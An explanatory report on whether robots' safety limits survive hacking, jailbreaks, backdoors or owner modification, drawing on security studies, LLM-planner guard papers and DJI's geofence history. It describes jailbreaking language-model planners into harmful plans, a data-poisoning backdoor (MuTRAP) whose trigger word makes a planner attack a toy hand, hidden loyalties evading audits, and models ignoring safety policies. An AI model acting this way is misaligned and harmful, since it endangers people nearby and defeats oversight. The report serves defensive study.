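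In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers deliberately built models with narrow hidden loyalties. They found that auditors who could only question the models missed most of these loyalties, while checks on the training data reliably found the harmful examples.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that military AI should follow the law rather than any individual. A robot soldier would then refuse an illegal order from the president, as a human soldier should. But if the law lets the military build robots that obey only the head of state, a robot that follows the law could do so. Legislators would have to change the law as well as the robots. They would also have to decide what a robot should do when it can't tell whether an order is legal, because doing nothing would put it among the passive 90%.

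Another difficulty is that in a coup both sides usually claim to be the lawful government. Human soldiers have the same problem, but they reach their own conclusions and some will refuse. Filan pointed out that a coup would be harder if the AI systems were as diverse as people. Robots running the same model might all make the same mistake about who is in charge.

The proposal also needs good security. If an army is built to obey one office, a hacker who can impersonate the holder of that office gains the same power without removing any limits.

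### Sceptics: insecure devices are not an army

People who find flaws in robots sometimes describe the consequences dramatically. Makris said that an attacker who spread an infection between Unitree's robots "might have access to an army of robots". Sceptics reply that hijacked robots are an ordinary device-security problem, and that even many of them would not be an army.

Few people have explicitly argued that an infection is unlikely to spread from robot to robot. The clearest example is TechRadar's news article about the Unitree flaw, *Calm down everyone*, which concludes that this "remains unlikely". An infection that could spread in a laboratory may not spread far outside it, because the robots have to be within range of one another, run the same vulnerable firmware and still be unpatched. Owners may also have put them on separate networks. This is a journalist's judgement, and the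 article does not estimate how much each obstacle would slow an infection.

The security researchers' findings strengthen the case. IOActive describes robots as "kinetic IoT devices", meaning internet-connected gadgets that can move. The flaws it found were mostly elementary. Robots shared one password across a whole product line, for example, or accepted new firmware without checking who had issued it. Makers of phones and computers learned to prevent such mistakes long ago, so preventing them in robots needs no new science. Surve and colleagues had found no major public attack on humanoids by 2025. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre say they want roboticists to take security seriously and do not mean to exaggerate the problem.

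However, ordinary security flaws can still cause large problems. *Robot hazards* (2018), a review of accidents and malfunctions involving robots, points out that well-known flaws had already been devastating when commercial computer networks spread. The remedies help only if makers use them, and none of the three robots that Apa tested in 2026 had the basic protections he had recommended nine years earlier. TechRadar also warns makers and operators against treating the danger as remote.

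The sceptics are more persuasive about armies than about individual injuries, since a single hacked robot arm can endanger the worker beside it. Their argument also does little to answer Davidson's. They doubt that a criminal could turn other people's household robots into a fighting force, whereas Davidson is concerned with robots that a government has bought, armed and trained for fighting.

### The questions on which they part

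Some of these disagreements would end if everyone had the same facts. Others would not.

- What survives a takeover? Safety engineers expect a separate safety controller to go on working after an intruder has gained root access, and security researchers expect most other limits to fail. Attacks on real robots can settle this for one design at a time, provided that the researchers record which layer they defeated and which they left alone.

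- Are intact limits enough? Asimov's poisoner left the robots' Laws as they were, and a coup leader might not need to alter a robot either. The useful tests are those in which an attacker leaves the software unchanged and instead misleads the robot or gives it orders that it accepts as genuine.

- What do owners do with the power to remove limits? DJI and its critics disagreed about how many pilots wanted to remove the geofence and how dangerous the result would be. Sales of modifications can show how popular they were, but only flight and accident records can show whether they caused harm.

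- How far can a takeover spread? Makris and Finisterre say that one robot could infect another, and TechRadar doubts that an outbreak would follow. The answer may be quite different for a fault in a maker's server, which doesn't require the robots to be near one another.

- Do numbers make a force? Davidson's 10% refers to a share of an army. The same share of the world's lawnmowers could not hold a government building, so a count of hijacked robots means little without knowing what they can do and whether anyone can direct them together.

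- Who should hold the keys? A maker that controls updates can repair every robot quickly, but it can also restrict machines that its customers have already bought. Owners can repair a robot that the maker has abandoned or remove a limit that protects their neighbours. A government can hold both to the law, although Davidson's plotters might be running the government. Evidence can show how each of them has used that power, but people would still disagree about who is entitled to it.

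## Which limits survive when someone else controls the robot's computer?

Someone with root access can change a speed cap stored in a file, or stop the program that reads it and command the motors directly. Every limit that runs on the hijacked computer has this weakness, however well designed it is.

A limit can survive if something the intruder can't reach enforces it, such as a separate safety controller or an emergency button wired straight to a power switch. Few published tests record which of these protections held. The most detailed tests date from 2017 and 2018, and makers have since repaired many of the flaws, so the results are not a guide to what an intruder could do to the same models today. They still show how a robot's layout decides which limits fail.

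### A safety board that the researchers did not defeat

In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues took over an ABB IRB 140, a six-jointed arm that lifts 6 kilograms and works inside a cage. Its cabinet contains a main computer that plans movements, an axis computer that drives the motors, and a safety board. The operator holds a tablet-like device called a teach pendant, which has a joystick, an emergency stop and a switch that must be held down for the arm to move in manual mode.

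The researchers gained full control of the main computer over the network without a valid password. That access would also have let them compromise the axis computer, even though it was a separate machine, because it fetched its software from the main computer at every start without checking who had issued it.

Users cannot reprogram the safety board, which consists mostly of simple circuits and relays (electrically operated switches) that block the robot when they detect a dangerous condition. The emergency stop and the key that selects manual or automatic mode are wired to this board. Quarta and colleagues report no attack that disabled it. This supports the safety engineers' view, but it would be stronger evidence if the team had tried to disable the board and failed.

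Several other protections did fail. The team halved a setting that controls how strongly the first joint corrects its position, and the tool strayed from its programmed line by up to 2 millimetres. An error that small is unlikely to hurt anyone nearby, but it can ruin the part. If the arm were welding car bodies, the error might leave a weak weld that injures someone years later, which an emergency stop in the factory could not prevent.

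Quarta and colleagues also altered the pendant's screen to show the motors off and the arm in manual mode when the motors were on and the arm was in automatic mode. A worker who believed the screen might walk up to the arm. The emergency button would still be there, but the worker would have no reason to press it until the arm moved, and the researchers warn that people may react too slowly to a sudden movement.

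For the most destructive attack, the team prepared false calibration data intended to drive the joints beyond their physical limits, but did not start the robot because it might have wrecked itself. A technician who normally operated the arm examined the files and confirmed that they would cause damage. The software checks on speed and position would not have prevented this, because an intruder could bypass them from the main computer.

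ABB's YuMi, a two-armed robot that works beside people without a cage, had no physical key for changing modes, so operators used a button on the pendant's screen. The researchers had no YuMi to test, but its software suggested an intruder could switch modes without the operator's involvement. If so, replacing the key with an on-screen button removed a protection that would have survived on the older arm. Quarta and colleagues noted that makers were gradually moving safety functions from wired circuits into software, which is more flexible.

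ABB patched or mitigated all the vulnerabilities that the team reported in its products.

### When the main computer can rewrite the safety settings

Even a well-protected safety controller has to be configured with the limits it enforces, and these vary from one installation to the next. An arm that packs biscuits can safely move faster than one that handles knives. In a small survey of robot users by Quarta and colleagues, 60% of the 20 respondents had customised the safety measures, and about 30% considered the defaults too limiting for some jobs. Installers want a convenient way to change the settings, and the main computer is convenient because it already has a screen.

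Letting the main computer change a separate safety controller's limits can defeat the purpose of separating them. Suppose the controller stops an arm that exceeds 250 millimetres a second. An intruder on the main computer raises that limit to 2,500. The controller still runs and its circuits are intact, but it now allows the arm to move ten times as fast.

In the Universal Robots arms that Lucas Apa examined for IOActive in 2017, one file set the general safety limits, the limits on each joint, the virtual planes around the workspace and the handling of signals from emergency buttons and sensors. Apa could not change these settings with ordinary commands over the arm's industrial network. With root access, however, he could replace the file, and the control program loaded the new settings when it restarted.

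The arm displayed a checksum, a short number calculated from its settings, which installers often wrote on the equipment so they could notice a change. This type of checksum catches accidental errors, but anyone who knows the formula can calculate a new one. Apa said an intruder could also make an altered settings file produce the original number, although he did not do this in his demonstration.

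An emergency button can have its own wire and still depend on software, if a settings file determines what the arm does when the signal arrives. Apa disabled the buttons and sensors by changing those settings. The control program accepted the altered limits, but because he used a simulator, his demonstration could not show whether a circuit inside a real arm would have cut the power anyway. He did not report which protections, if any, remained.

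There is less evidence for the other robots in the study. In *Hacking Robots Before Skynet*, Cerrudo and Apa list humanoids from SoftBank, UBTECH and ROBOTIS, industrial arms from Universal Robots and Rethink Robotics, and control technology from Asratec. ITPro's *Researchers warn against 'hackable' robots* reported that intruders could allegedly turn off collision avoidance on Rethink's Baxter and Sawyer. According to Computer Weekly's *Industrial robots a security risk, warns IOActive*, intruders could also remotely disable safety features on SoftBank's NAO and Pepper. The study's total of nearly 50 vulnerabilities counts software flaws, so it doesn't show how many limits would have held after an intruder got in.

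Makers responded at different speeds. Rethink appeared to have patched the major problems by February 2017, but Apa found the Universal Robots flaws still present in the May 2017 software. SoftBank told IOActive that it planned to issue patches, but had released none when Fortune (2017) covered the research that August. A later CISA advisory credits Cerrudo and Apa with first disclosing a Universal Robots flaw that Quarta's team also reported. Universal Robots advised users, among other measures, to let only trusted people touch the control box and teach pendant.

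### Ransomware and the factory reset

A factory reset is meant to restore a machine to the state in which it was sold, so owners may count on it to undo a takeover. In March 2018 Cerrudo and Apa showed that a reset could fail too. IOActive's *Robots Want Bitcoins too!* (2018) describes their ransomware for NAO, a small humanoid used mainly in research and education, and Pepper, a larger one that greets customers in shops. Ransomware is malicious software that disables a machine until its owner pays. Theirs was a proof of concept that they did not release against anyone's robots.

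The attack software altered the files that contain a robot's behaviours, so a Pepper robot programmed to welcome customers could insult them instead. It also disabled administration features and disrupted the factory reset that an owner would need to remove the attack software. It could disrupt the reset because the reset depended on software that the intruder could change.

When IOActive's own robot malfunctioned during the research, the company had to ship it to the United States for repair, wait a couple of weeks and pay the shipping and customs costs. SoftBank had known since January 2017 about the flaw that let the ransomware in, but IOActive knew of no fix when it published the details 14 months later.

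The researchers suggested that criminals might make industrial robots move violently, but they did not demonstrate this. They also did not report testing an emergency stop or any hardware limit on NAO or Pepper. They showed that an intruder could prevent the owner from recovering the robot, but not that the robots could become physically dangerous.

### How strong is a motor without its software limits?

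No software can make a motor exceed its physical maximum. The torque, or turning force, at a robot's joint is roughly

torque = N × k × I

where I is the current through the motor, k is the torque that the motor produces per ampere, and N is the gear ratio. A software limit on force usually works by capping I. Without the cap, a motor that is being held still can draw a current of at most about V/R, the supply voltage divided by the electrical resistance of its windings.

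Suppose a joint has a 48-volt supply, a resistance of 0.4 ohms, a torque constant k of 0.1 newton-metres per ampere and a 10:1 gearbox. If software caps the current at 25 amperes, the joint produces 25 newton-metres, which pushes with 50 newtons at the end of a half-metre arm, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. Without the cap, the current could reach 120 amperes and the push 240 newtons, nearly five times as much. A fuse or the motor's own electronics might stop the current from getting that high.

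A motor's physical limit survives the takeover, but the designer chose the motor for the robot's work and may have relied on software to make it safe around people. A toy can have motors too weak to hurt anyone, but a humanoid needs strong legs to stand up. The most useful protection is a cap on motor current that the main computer cannot change. Surve and colleagues recommend hard limits at the control level of humanoids, along with checks in the layers above.

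Capping a motor or cutting its power does not help when the danger comes from the motor stopping. In tests IOActive reported in 2026, an intruder could turn off a window-cleaning robot's suction motors while the robot was working. A robot that relies on suction to stay on the glass could then fall. An emergency stop that cut all the power would have the same effect.

### Industrial arms in 2026

In May 2026 Universal Robots disclosed another serious flaw in its arms' software. According to Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), someone who could reach a particular network service on the arm could run commands on its operating system without logging in. This was possible only if the owner had turned the service on, and company firewalls normally block direct access from the internet. The maker fixed the flaw in version 5.25.1 of its PolyScope 5 software, and CISA had received no reports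 of anyone exploiting it.

The advisory confirms that an intruder could compromise the controller, but does not explain whether the intruder could also change the safety settings, as Apa did in 2017. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, said in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that the least severe outcome was complete control of one arm, which "may pose hazards to humans". She described the computer that runs the arm's applications as a general-purpose Linux machine. That description does not establish what a separate safety circuit would do if the Linux machine sent it dangerous commands or new settings.

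The flaw's severity score of 9.8 out of 10 reflects its effects on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a computer system. The standard scoring system has no separate measure of injury, so an arm with a reliable wired stop and an arm without one could receive the same score. IOActive helped develop an alternative system for robots in 2018 because the standard one left out physical safety.

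In 2026, as in 2017, a network flaw could give an outsider control of the computer in a widely used robot arm. Public sources do not show whether the arm's safety limits would now hold after such a takeover.

### A humanoid, limit by limit

The 2025 assessment of the Unitree G1 by Mayoral-Vilches suggests that humanoids have more of their protection in software. The board in the robot's chest combines an eight-core processor with power electronics and connections to the motors and sensors. One master program starts and supervises the others, including those for movement, voice and software updates. Someone who controls the master program can stop any of these programs or replace them with other versions.

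Mayoral-Vilches considers the G1's security probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot he has studied. The robot generates new passwords at every start and encrypts its settings files in two layers. He broke one layer, which used the same key on every G1. The other is tied to the individual robot, and he could not fully break it by studying the files. But this encryption mainly protects files copied from the robot. The running programs must decrypt the settings to use them, so the encryption offers much less protection against an intruder who can read the robot's memory or change those programs.

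He also describes weaknesses in how the processor checks its software at start-up, and found no dedicated security chip. An intruder who exploited one of these weaknesses could install changes beneath the operating system, where ordinary security software might miss them.

The table assumes that an intruder has root access to the computer running the main movement program, whether through the Bluetooth flaw that Makris and Finisterre found or in some other way. The G1 has two computers, and access to one does not necessarily give access to the other.

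| Limit on the G1 | Where it runs | Does it survive root access? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules about which spoken requests to accept | Voice and chat programs on the robot, with help from an outside server | No. The intruder can bypass them and command the movement program |
| Obstacle avoidance | Software on the robot | No |
| Software caps on speed and joint movement | Probably the movement program | No, if they run there |
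| Block on advanced movements in the cheaper G1 AIR | Control software | No. Researchers say they removed it |
| Checks on who may give commands | Programs on the robot and the maker's servers | No. Checks on the servers remain, but the intruder no longer needs the servers |
| Balanced halt after a wireless stop message | Software on the robot in Ding and colleagues' test cell | No. The intruder can make the software ignore the message |
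| Check on the robot's software at start-up | The main processor | Uncertain, because of the weaknesses in its start-up protection |
| Current cap in each motor's own electronics | Not publicly known | Not publicly known. It depends on whether the main computer can change the cap |
| Separate safety controller or hard-wired stop | Not publicly known whether the robot has one | Not publicly known |
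| Greatest torque the motors can produce | Motors, gears and power supply | Yes, but it may be far above a safe level |

Most of the "no" entries are inferences from where the software runs, since nobody has published a test that removes the G1's limits one at a time. The strongest direct evidence comes from *Skynet Starter Kit*, a 2025 conference talk in which Qu and two other researchers said they had altered the G1 AIR's control software and unlocked movements that Unitree had deliberately disabled on consumer models. This is the team's own claim in a summary of the talk, but it fits the robot's design. If two models have similar bodies and the cheaper one has some abilities switched off, its motors can already perform those movements and only software prevents them.

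An intruder would not always need root access to get past the limits in the first row, because people can also talk a language model into ignoring its rules.

The two "not publicly known" rows matter most to someone standing next to the robot. Mayoral-Vilches describes the main board and its programs in detail, but his account of the hardware includes no separate safety controller and no torque cap that the main computer cannot change. The G1 may still have them, since he was studying its cybersecurity, not certifying its safety.

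An independent laboratory could answer both questions with a G1 hanging in a support harness, where it cannot fall on anyone. The testers would gain root access, command a joint to push against a force sensor harder than its normal limit, and see where the force levelled off. They would then try every way of stopping the robot with its software set to ignore stop commands. If only removing the battery worked, buyers would need to know that before letting the robot work within reach of people.

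## Can the limits fail while the software is intact?

An intruder with root access can defeat a limit by changing it, but a limit can also fail when nobody has touched the robot's software. Asimov's poisoner, for example, left the Laws alone and deceived the robots that followed them. Written rules in a language-model planner work only if the model interprets the situation correctly and keeps following the rules when a user argues with it. A safety filter can't be swayed by argument, but it relies on a few numbers that someone chose before the robot started work.

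### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind's researchers call a planner's written rules a robot constitution. People wrote the short constitution for AutoRT, but nobody can list every way a robot might hurt someone in a kitchen or a hospital ward. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) therefore describes how AI models can write the rules and then amend them automatically. The amendments tended to make the rules more general and could improve the results of both human-written and generated constitutions on ASIMOV, a set of test questions released with the paper.

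In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues introduced a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. One part tests whether a model understands common dangers, such as lifting a box that is too heavy or handing a child a hot cup of coffee. Another tests whether it keeps to the limits of a particular robot body, such as how far the robot can reach or how hard it may push. A third uses video to test whether the model notices a danger as it develops.

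Models understood danger better from text than from video, and they had trouble keeping to the limits of a specific body. Smaller and faster models usually did worse, which is a problem for robots because they need quick answers and may have to run a small model onboard. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning helped models keep to the safety constraints.

Jindal and colleagues hope that such systems will one day meet the industrial standards that grade safety functions by reliability. A benchmark score is far from enough to show that they do, because it counts correct answers to a fixed set of questions and can't show how often a working robot would make a dangerous mistake. The three parts also don't test whether a determined user can persuade the model to ignore a rule.

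Google DeepMind added another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. It tests planners that direct a separate model, which moves the robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, the planner has to refuse tasks that break its operating rules and trigger a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close. It must also hold back tasks the robot probably can't do, and ask a human for help when an instruction is unclear.

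Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes Google's newest planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, as the company's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and responding to people nearby. Google also reports that it beat the previous version and other companies' leading models on tests of both. These claims come from the model's developer.

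Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the model's uses and limitations, tells customers not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a robot's ability to stop when people approach as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the company leaves collision avoidance to separate low-level systems.

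*ARC* (2026), which proposes its own certification scheme for robots, objects that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model rather than a whole installed system. A planner could score well on the benchmark even if no one had decided what a particular robot may do at a particular site, such as whether it may enter a hospital's medicine store at night.

### A guard that checks the plan

In 2024, researchers used prompts to make robots with language-model planners break their rules, often succeeding on every attempt. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents a defense called RoboGuard, which checks the plan before the robot acts on it.

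The robot's designer first gives RoboGuard a list of rules and a description of what the robot can do. The researchers used three rules, which were to respect privacy, not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. The robot keeps a map of the places and objects around it while it works, and RoboGuard passes this map to a second language model.

The second model takes the rules one at a time and converts each into constraints for the robot's current surroundings. If the map shows a person, a drill and a doorway, the constraints might be that the robot must never drive to the person, must never inspect the drill, and must leave the doorway if it goes there. The model writes them in temporal logic, a formal notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. It does not receive the user's request, so the user cannot directly influence the constraints by how they word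 it.

The planner does receive the request and proposes a list of actions. RoboGuard translates the list into the same notation, and an ordinary program checks it one action at a time. The robot carries out the plan if it satisfies every constraint; otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with a plan built from the constraints.

The checking program mathematically guarantees that an approved plan satisfies the constraints, but it can't ensure that the constraints are right, because a language model wrote them. When the researchers stopped this model from reasoning step by step, it began to leave out constraints and get others wrong, and the share of attacks that succeeded in an office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

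For their main tests, Ravichandran and colleagues chose seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person. They phrased each task in ten ways and tried each phrasing in three kinds of simulated surroundings, for 210 attempts per type of attack. The planner, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, refused almost all of the blunt requests. An automated attack made it produce unsafe plans in 92.3% of attempts, but only 2.3% led to unsafe behaviour when RoboGuard checked the plans.

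This result is the basis for the paper's headline claim of a cut from 92% to below 2.5%, and it applies to attacks prepared without access to the guard. An attacker who could see and adapt to the robot's map and the guard's constraints succeeded in 5.2% of attempts, or about 11 out of 210.

Ravichandran and colleagues also tested RoboGuard on a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal. All the automated attacks worked without the guard and none worked with it. The guarded robot still completed all ten harmless tasks. They point out that they could set up harder situations in simulation than in the real buildings.

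A small failure rate matters more when a person is attacking the limits than when faults occur at random, because a person can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.3% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and an owner might notice the failed ones.

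RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one trial, the researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so no constraint applied and the robot began to explore. When the robot detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a new constraint and blocked the next step. If the robot had misidentified the person as a coat stand, nothing would have triggered that constraint.

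RoboGuard works on planners that choose from a list of named actions, such as "go to" or "inspect". Some newer models turn camera images and instructions directly into motor commands, and Ravichandran and colleagues say these need their own guards. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics 2 uses such a model to control a whole humanoid, with ER 2 giving higher-level direction.

An owner who has the planner's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can retrain the model to ignore its rules and run it without the guard, so the owner doesn't need to trick either one.

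### How guards did with the models of 2026

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) repeated RoboGuard's benchmark of 70 requests with a newer Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, instead of GPT-4o. Seven attacks got past RoboGuard. Two got past a much simpler setup where a model judged the plan, and none got past RuleGraph, the guard the paper proposes.

The new test replaced the language model throughout, so the result does not show that RoboGuard has become about four times weaker since 2025. The planner, the guard or both may have caused the difference. The result suggests that a guard containing a language model is only as dependable as that model. Changing the model, perhaps to save money, can weaken the guard even if nobody alters its rules.

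RuleGraph's perfect score was reported by its own designers. They checked that it wasn't refusing everything, and it completed all 40 harmless instructions. But 70 requests are too few to show that a guard never fails. Even if the requests were independent, a guard that blocked all 70 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 4%.

*LEASH* (November 2026) tested another guard with some of the strongest models then available. In simulation, the guard cut the share of runs in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caused harm from 11.23% to zero, and Astra safely completed slightly more of its tasks. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also caused no observed harm when run on a physical robot with the guard.

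Each of those four models had only 13 runs on the robot, so the true rate of harm could be as high as about one in five. Grok 4.7 still caused harm in 38.46% of runs with the same guard. Some of the harm from Grok and GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, came from unstable movement rather than dangerous decisions, and improving the written rules would not prevent that movement. In some simulated runs, Gemini 4 Argon appeared to ignore the safety policy entirely.

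The more capable models of 2026 still needed a guard, and the same guard worked much better with some of them than with others. A buyer therefore can't judge how well a robot's written limits will work from the rules alone, or from tests of the guard with a different planner.

### The robot that stabbed a toy hand

*Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026), an October news story about a robot's planner, reported that researchers at the robotics conference IROS 2026 had shown how a single word could make a robot attack a "human" hand with a knife. The headline called the robot "hacked".

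The research behind the story, *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), used a Universal Robots arm on a wheeled base, not a humanoid, with a toy knife and a toy hand. The researchers poisoned some of the data used to adapt a language model to household tasks, and nobody broke into the robot. A small add-on to the model learned the harmful behaviour, while the large model on the server stayed the same.

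When a request contained a secret trigger word, the poisoned planners produced the harmful plan in at least 97% of tests across seven language models. Without the trigger, they gave correct, harmless plans at least 99% of the time and completed household tasks in a simulator about as often as planners trained on clean data.

This is a simple backdoor of the kind that Banerjee and Aarne considered feasible. The experiment provides little evidence about whether built-in limits would have held, because it did not test a planner with written rules, a guard or a safety filter. But it shows that unaltered software can be dangerous from the day it arrives. A signature would confirm that the supplier had issued the add-on, and the add-on would probably pass a benchmark that never used the trigger word.

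A guard like RoboGuard might have stopped the arm, because it checks plans regardless of why the planner produced them, and the plan in the demonstration included an explicit step to cut the hand. Al Nahian and colleagues left defences to future work.

### How a safety filter keeps its distance

A safety filter compares each movement with a mathematical condition. Let d be the distance between the robot and a person, d_min the minimum distance that the robot must keep, and v the speed at which it is closing the gap. A common type of filter, called a control barrier function, permits a movement only if

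v ≤ λ(d − d_min)

λ (lambda) sets how much approach speed the robot is permitted for each metre of spare distance, d − d_min. Suppose λ is 2 per second and d_min is 0.5 metres. A robot 1.0 metre from a person has 0.5 metres to spare, so it may approach at 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 metre per second. At 0.6 metres it may approach at only 0.2 metres per second. If the robot always moved at the highest permitted speed, it would halve the spare distance about every 0.35 seconds and never reach d_min.

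The table shows what happens if someone sets d_min to 0 and leaves everything else the same.

| Distance to the person | Highest closing speed, d_min = 0.5 m | Highest closing speed, d_min = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.2 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.4 m | Must back away at 0.2 m/s or faster | 0.8 m/s |

At 0.6 metres the robot may now approach six times as fast, and the filter still reports success because the movement satisfies the condition.

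A robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch them, so a low minimum distance from people is sometimes correct. A maker therefore can't simply lock in one value at the factory.

If a sensor measures a person's distance as 0.9 metres when it is 0.6, the filter with d_min at 0.5 will permit a speed of 0.8 metres per second instead of 0.2.

The condition also assumes that the robot can slow down as quickly as the formula requires. Suppose a designer wants faster work and raises λ to 10. A robot approaching at 1.0 metre per second may now keep that speed until it is 0.1 metres from the minimum distance. If its motors can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 0.125 metres to stop, so it will overshoot the minimum distance by 2.5 centimetres and, if d_min is 0, hit the person.

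### Seven filters fail on ordinary requests

In *Not an Accident*, Tiffany Bao and colleagues showed that a user can exploit such weaknesses through ordinary requests. They studied seven filters, including the control barrier function and several related designs. They assumed an attacker who has no password or special access and uses the robot like any other customer or patient.

In one example, a hospital robot is delivering medicine when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water. The robot can do either job safely. But if it fits the new job into its schedule, it may start the next movement from a position or at a speed that its filter can't handle. RoboGuard probably wouldn't help, because neither request breaks a rule.

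In one of their simulated collisions, the humanoid was moving its arm towards its original target after an added stop. The filter detected the obstacle and commanded the arm away from it, but the arm was moving too fast to turn in time. When the researchers raised the filter's setting for how quickly the robot must get back to safety, the failure disappeared, but it came back at still higher values.

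It came back because the part of the arm nearest the obstacle changed from the wrist to the elbow during the movement. In some positions the motors could not produce the correction the filter required, so the filter had no safe command to give. Only a narrow range of settings worked, and that range would be different for another task or obstacle. Bao and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the way the filters calculate a safe command for the present moment without checking whether it leads to a position with no safe command.

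In simulation, the team found a collision for each of the seven filters in a scene with a single obstacle. They then repeated one randomly chosen case per filter on a real Unitree G1, and all seven filters failed again. The real tests used only the robot's upper body and a stationary obstacle. The researchers also chose where to put the obstacle in the simulated scenes, which a hospital visitor usually couldn't do.

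The paper also compares an automated search for harmful requests with random choice. According to the abstract, the search found three times as many, but the introduction gives 1.86 times. The results support the lower figure, with 3,277 harmful requests against 1,760. The number of test scenarios is also inconsistent, with 35 in the text and 40 in the results table, and the table's percentages are correct only for 40.

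The randomly chosen requests caused a failure 35.2% of the time, which is more worrying than either multiple. That rate can't be applied to ordinary requests, because the researchers used only scenarios they already knew to be vulnerable. They say they can't estimate how common such scenarios are.

The attacker in these tests also knows the filter's settings, the positions of the obstacles and the robot's next task. Someone could learn the settings by buying the same model and studying it, but would still need to watch the building and get the timing right. The tests left out errors from a robot's own cameras and mapping, which could affect whether the attack works. Makers have not yet built these filters into the standard settings of humanoids on sale, so the experiments do not show that a robot bought today has this flaw.

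As a practical remedy, Bao and colleagues suggest that robots should not fit new requests between tasks they have already scheduled. A hospital robot would then have to finish its medicine round before fetching anyone a glass of water.

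## What have owners done when they could remove the limits?

Laboratory tests can show that someone could remove a robot's limits, but not how many owners would do it or what they would do afterwards. The best evidence about this comes from DJI's consumer drones. A person steers the drone, but its onboard software keeps it steady and can refuse a command. Owners have been removing DJI's limits since at least 2017.

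### How the limits worked

DJI (2025) says it introduced geofencing in 2013, when there were few formal rules for flying drones. It expanded the system in November 2015, a few months after consumer drones flew close to airliners at New York's JFK airport three days in a row (Leswing, *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*, 2015). The geofences also covered prisons and power plants.

In the strictest zones, a drone would not take off. Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* quotes DJI as saying that a drone arriving from outside slowed down at the boundary and hovered. If it got in, it landed automatically, and the pilot could steer it only sideways on the way down.

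DJI drones also broadcast their own position and the pilot's. This signal doesn't restrict flight, but anyone with the right receiver, such as DJI's AeroScope, can use it to find the pilot.

### The modifications of 2017

By June 2017 a small Russian business called CopterSafe was selling ways around these limits. VICE's *Drone Pilots Are Buying Russian Software to Hack Their Way Past DJI's No Fly Zones* describes two kinds of product, downloadable software and circuits that misled the drone's positioning software. A software patch for one popular model, the Mavic Pro, cost $200. IBTimes UK listed other restrictions that CopterSafe offered to remove, including those on height, climbing and descending speed, and batteries from other makers.

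On some models, pilots could avoid asking DJI to unlock a zone by switching off satellite positioning, but the drone then lost functions such as flying home by itself. CopterSafe's customers kept those functions and could also fly in places that DJI would not normally unlock, such as directly above a runway.

CopterSafe's spokesperson told VICE that geofencing was very important, but that limits should follow local law. He had the idea for the business when his aerial video company couldn't film in places where local authorities had given it permission to fly. Some pilots had less practical reasons for removing the limits. Murison mentions reports of pilots holding altitude photo contests, and IBTimes UK published an image of a drone flying 5,600 feet (about 1,700 metres) above Moscow.

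Hobbyists also shared their own free methods in social media groups. Kevin Finisterre, who had ordered from CopterSafe and vouched for it, was behind another free method, known as "Red Herring". He told VICE that there were much simpler methods than the ones most pilots were trying, but that "everyone wants an easy tool they can just click on, or pay for".

DJI withdrew the vulnerable versions of its firmware from its servers and automatically updated drones running them. In a statement that summer, DJI said that the update fixed the reported problems, that it would make further repairs without announcing them, and that its warranty would not cover damage caused by modifications. Christian Struwe, who handled DJI's public policy in Europe, warned that disabling one safety feature could accidentally disable others and make the drone behave unpredictably.

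In 2023, after the update, researchers still documented 16 vulnerabilities across four DJI models, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI*. Some of the flaws let them change data such as a drone's serial number. DJI's newer firmware may be harder to change, since Digital Camera World's *The US never conducted its promised security review of DJI* (2026) reports that a security company hired by DJI failed to jailbreak two current models.

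It is unclear how many pilots modified their drones in 2017. DJI described them as a very small minority, and CopterSafe said its customers were very happy, but neither company gave a number.

### DJI stops blocking flights

On 13 January 2025 DJI began removing the block for everyone in the United States. The former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", and the app showed the official map from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* reports that pilots near airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires would see a warning but could keep flying. Owners only had to connect the app to the internet and accept an update.

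The United Kingdom and several European Union countries received the change in 2024. In November 2025 DJI extended it to all its remaining markets and said it would close, early in 2026, its service for unlocking zones, since no locked zones would remain.

DJI's reasons resembled the complaints pilots had made in 2017. In a second statement, DJI said the no-fly zones had often placed "an unnecessary burden on operators". Pilots, including some who worked for emergency services, could get official approval instantly and still have to wait for DJI to review the same flight by hand. In 2017 the company had told Murison that such problems were rare.

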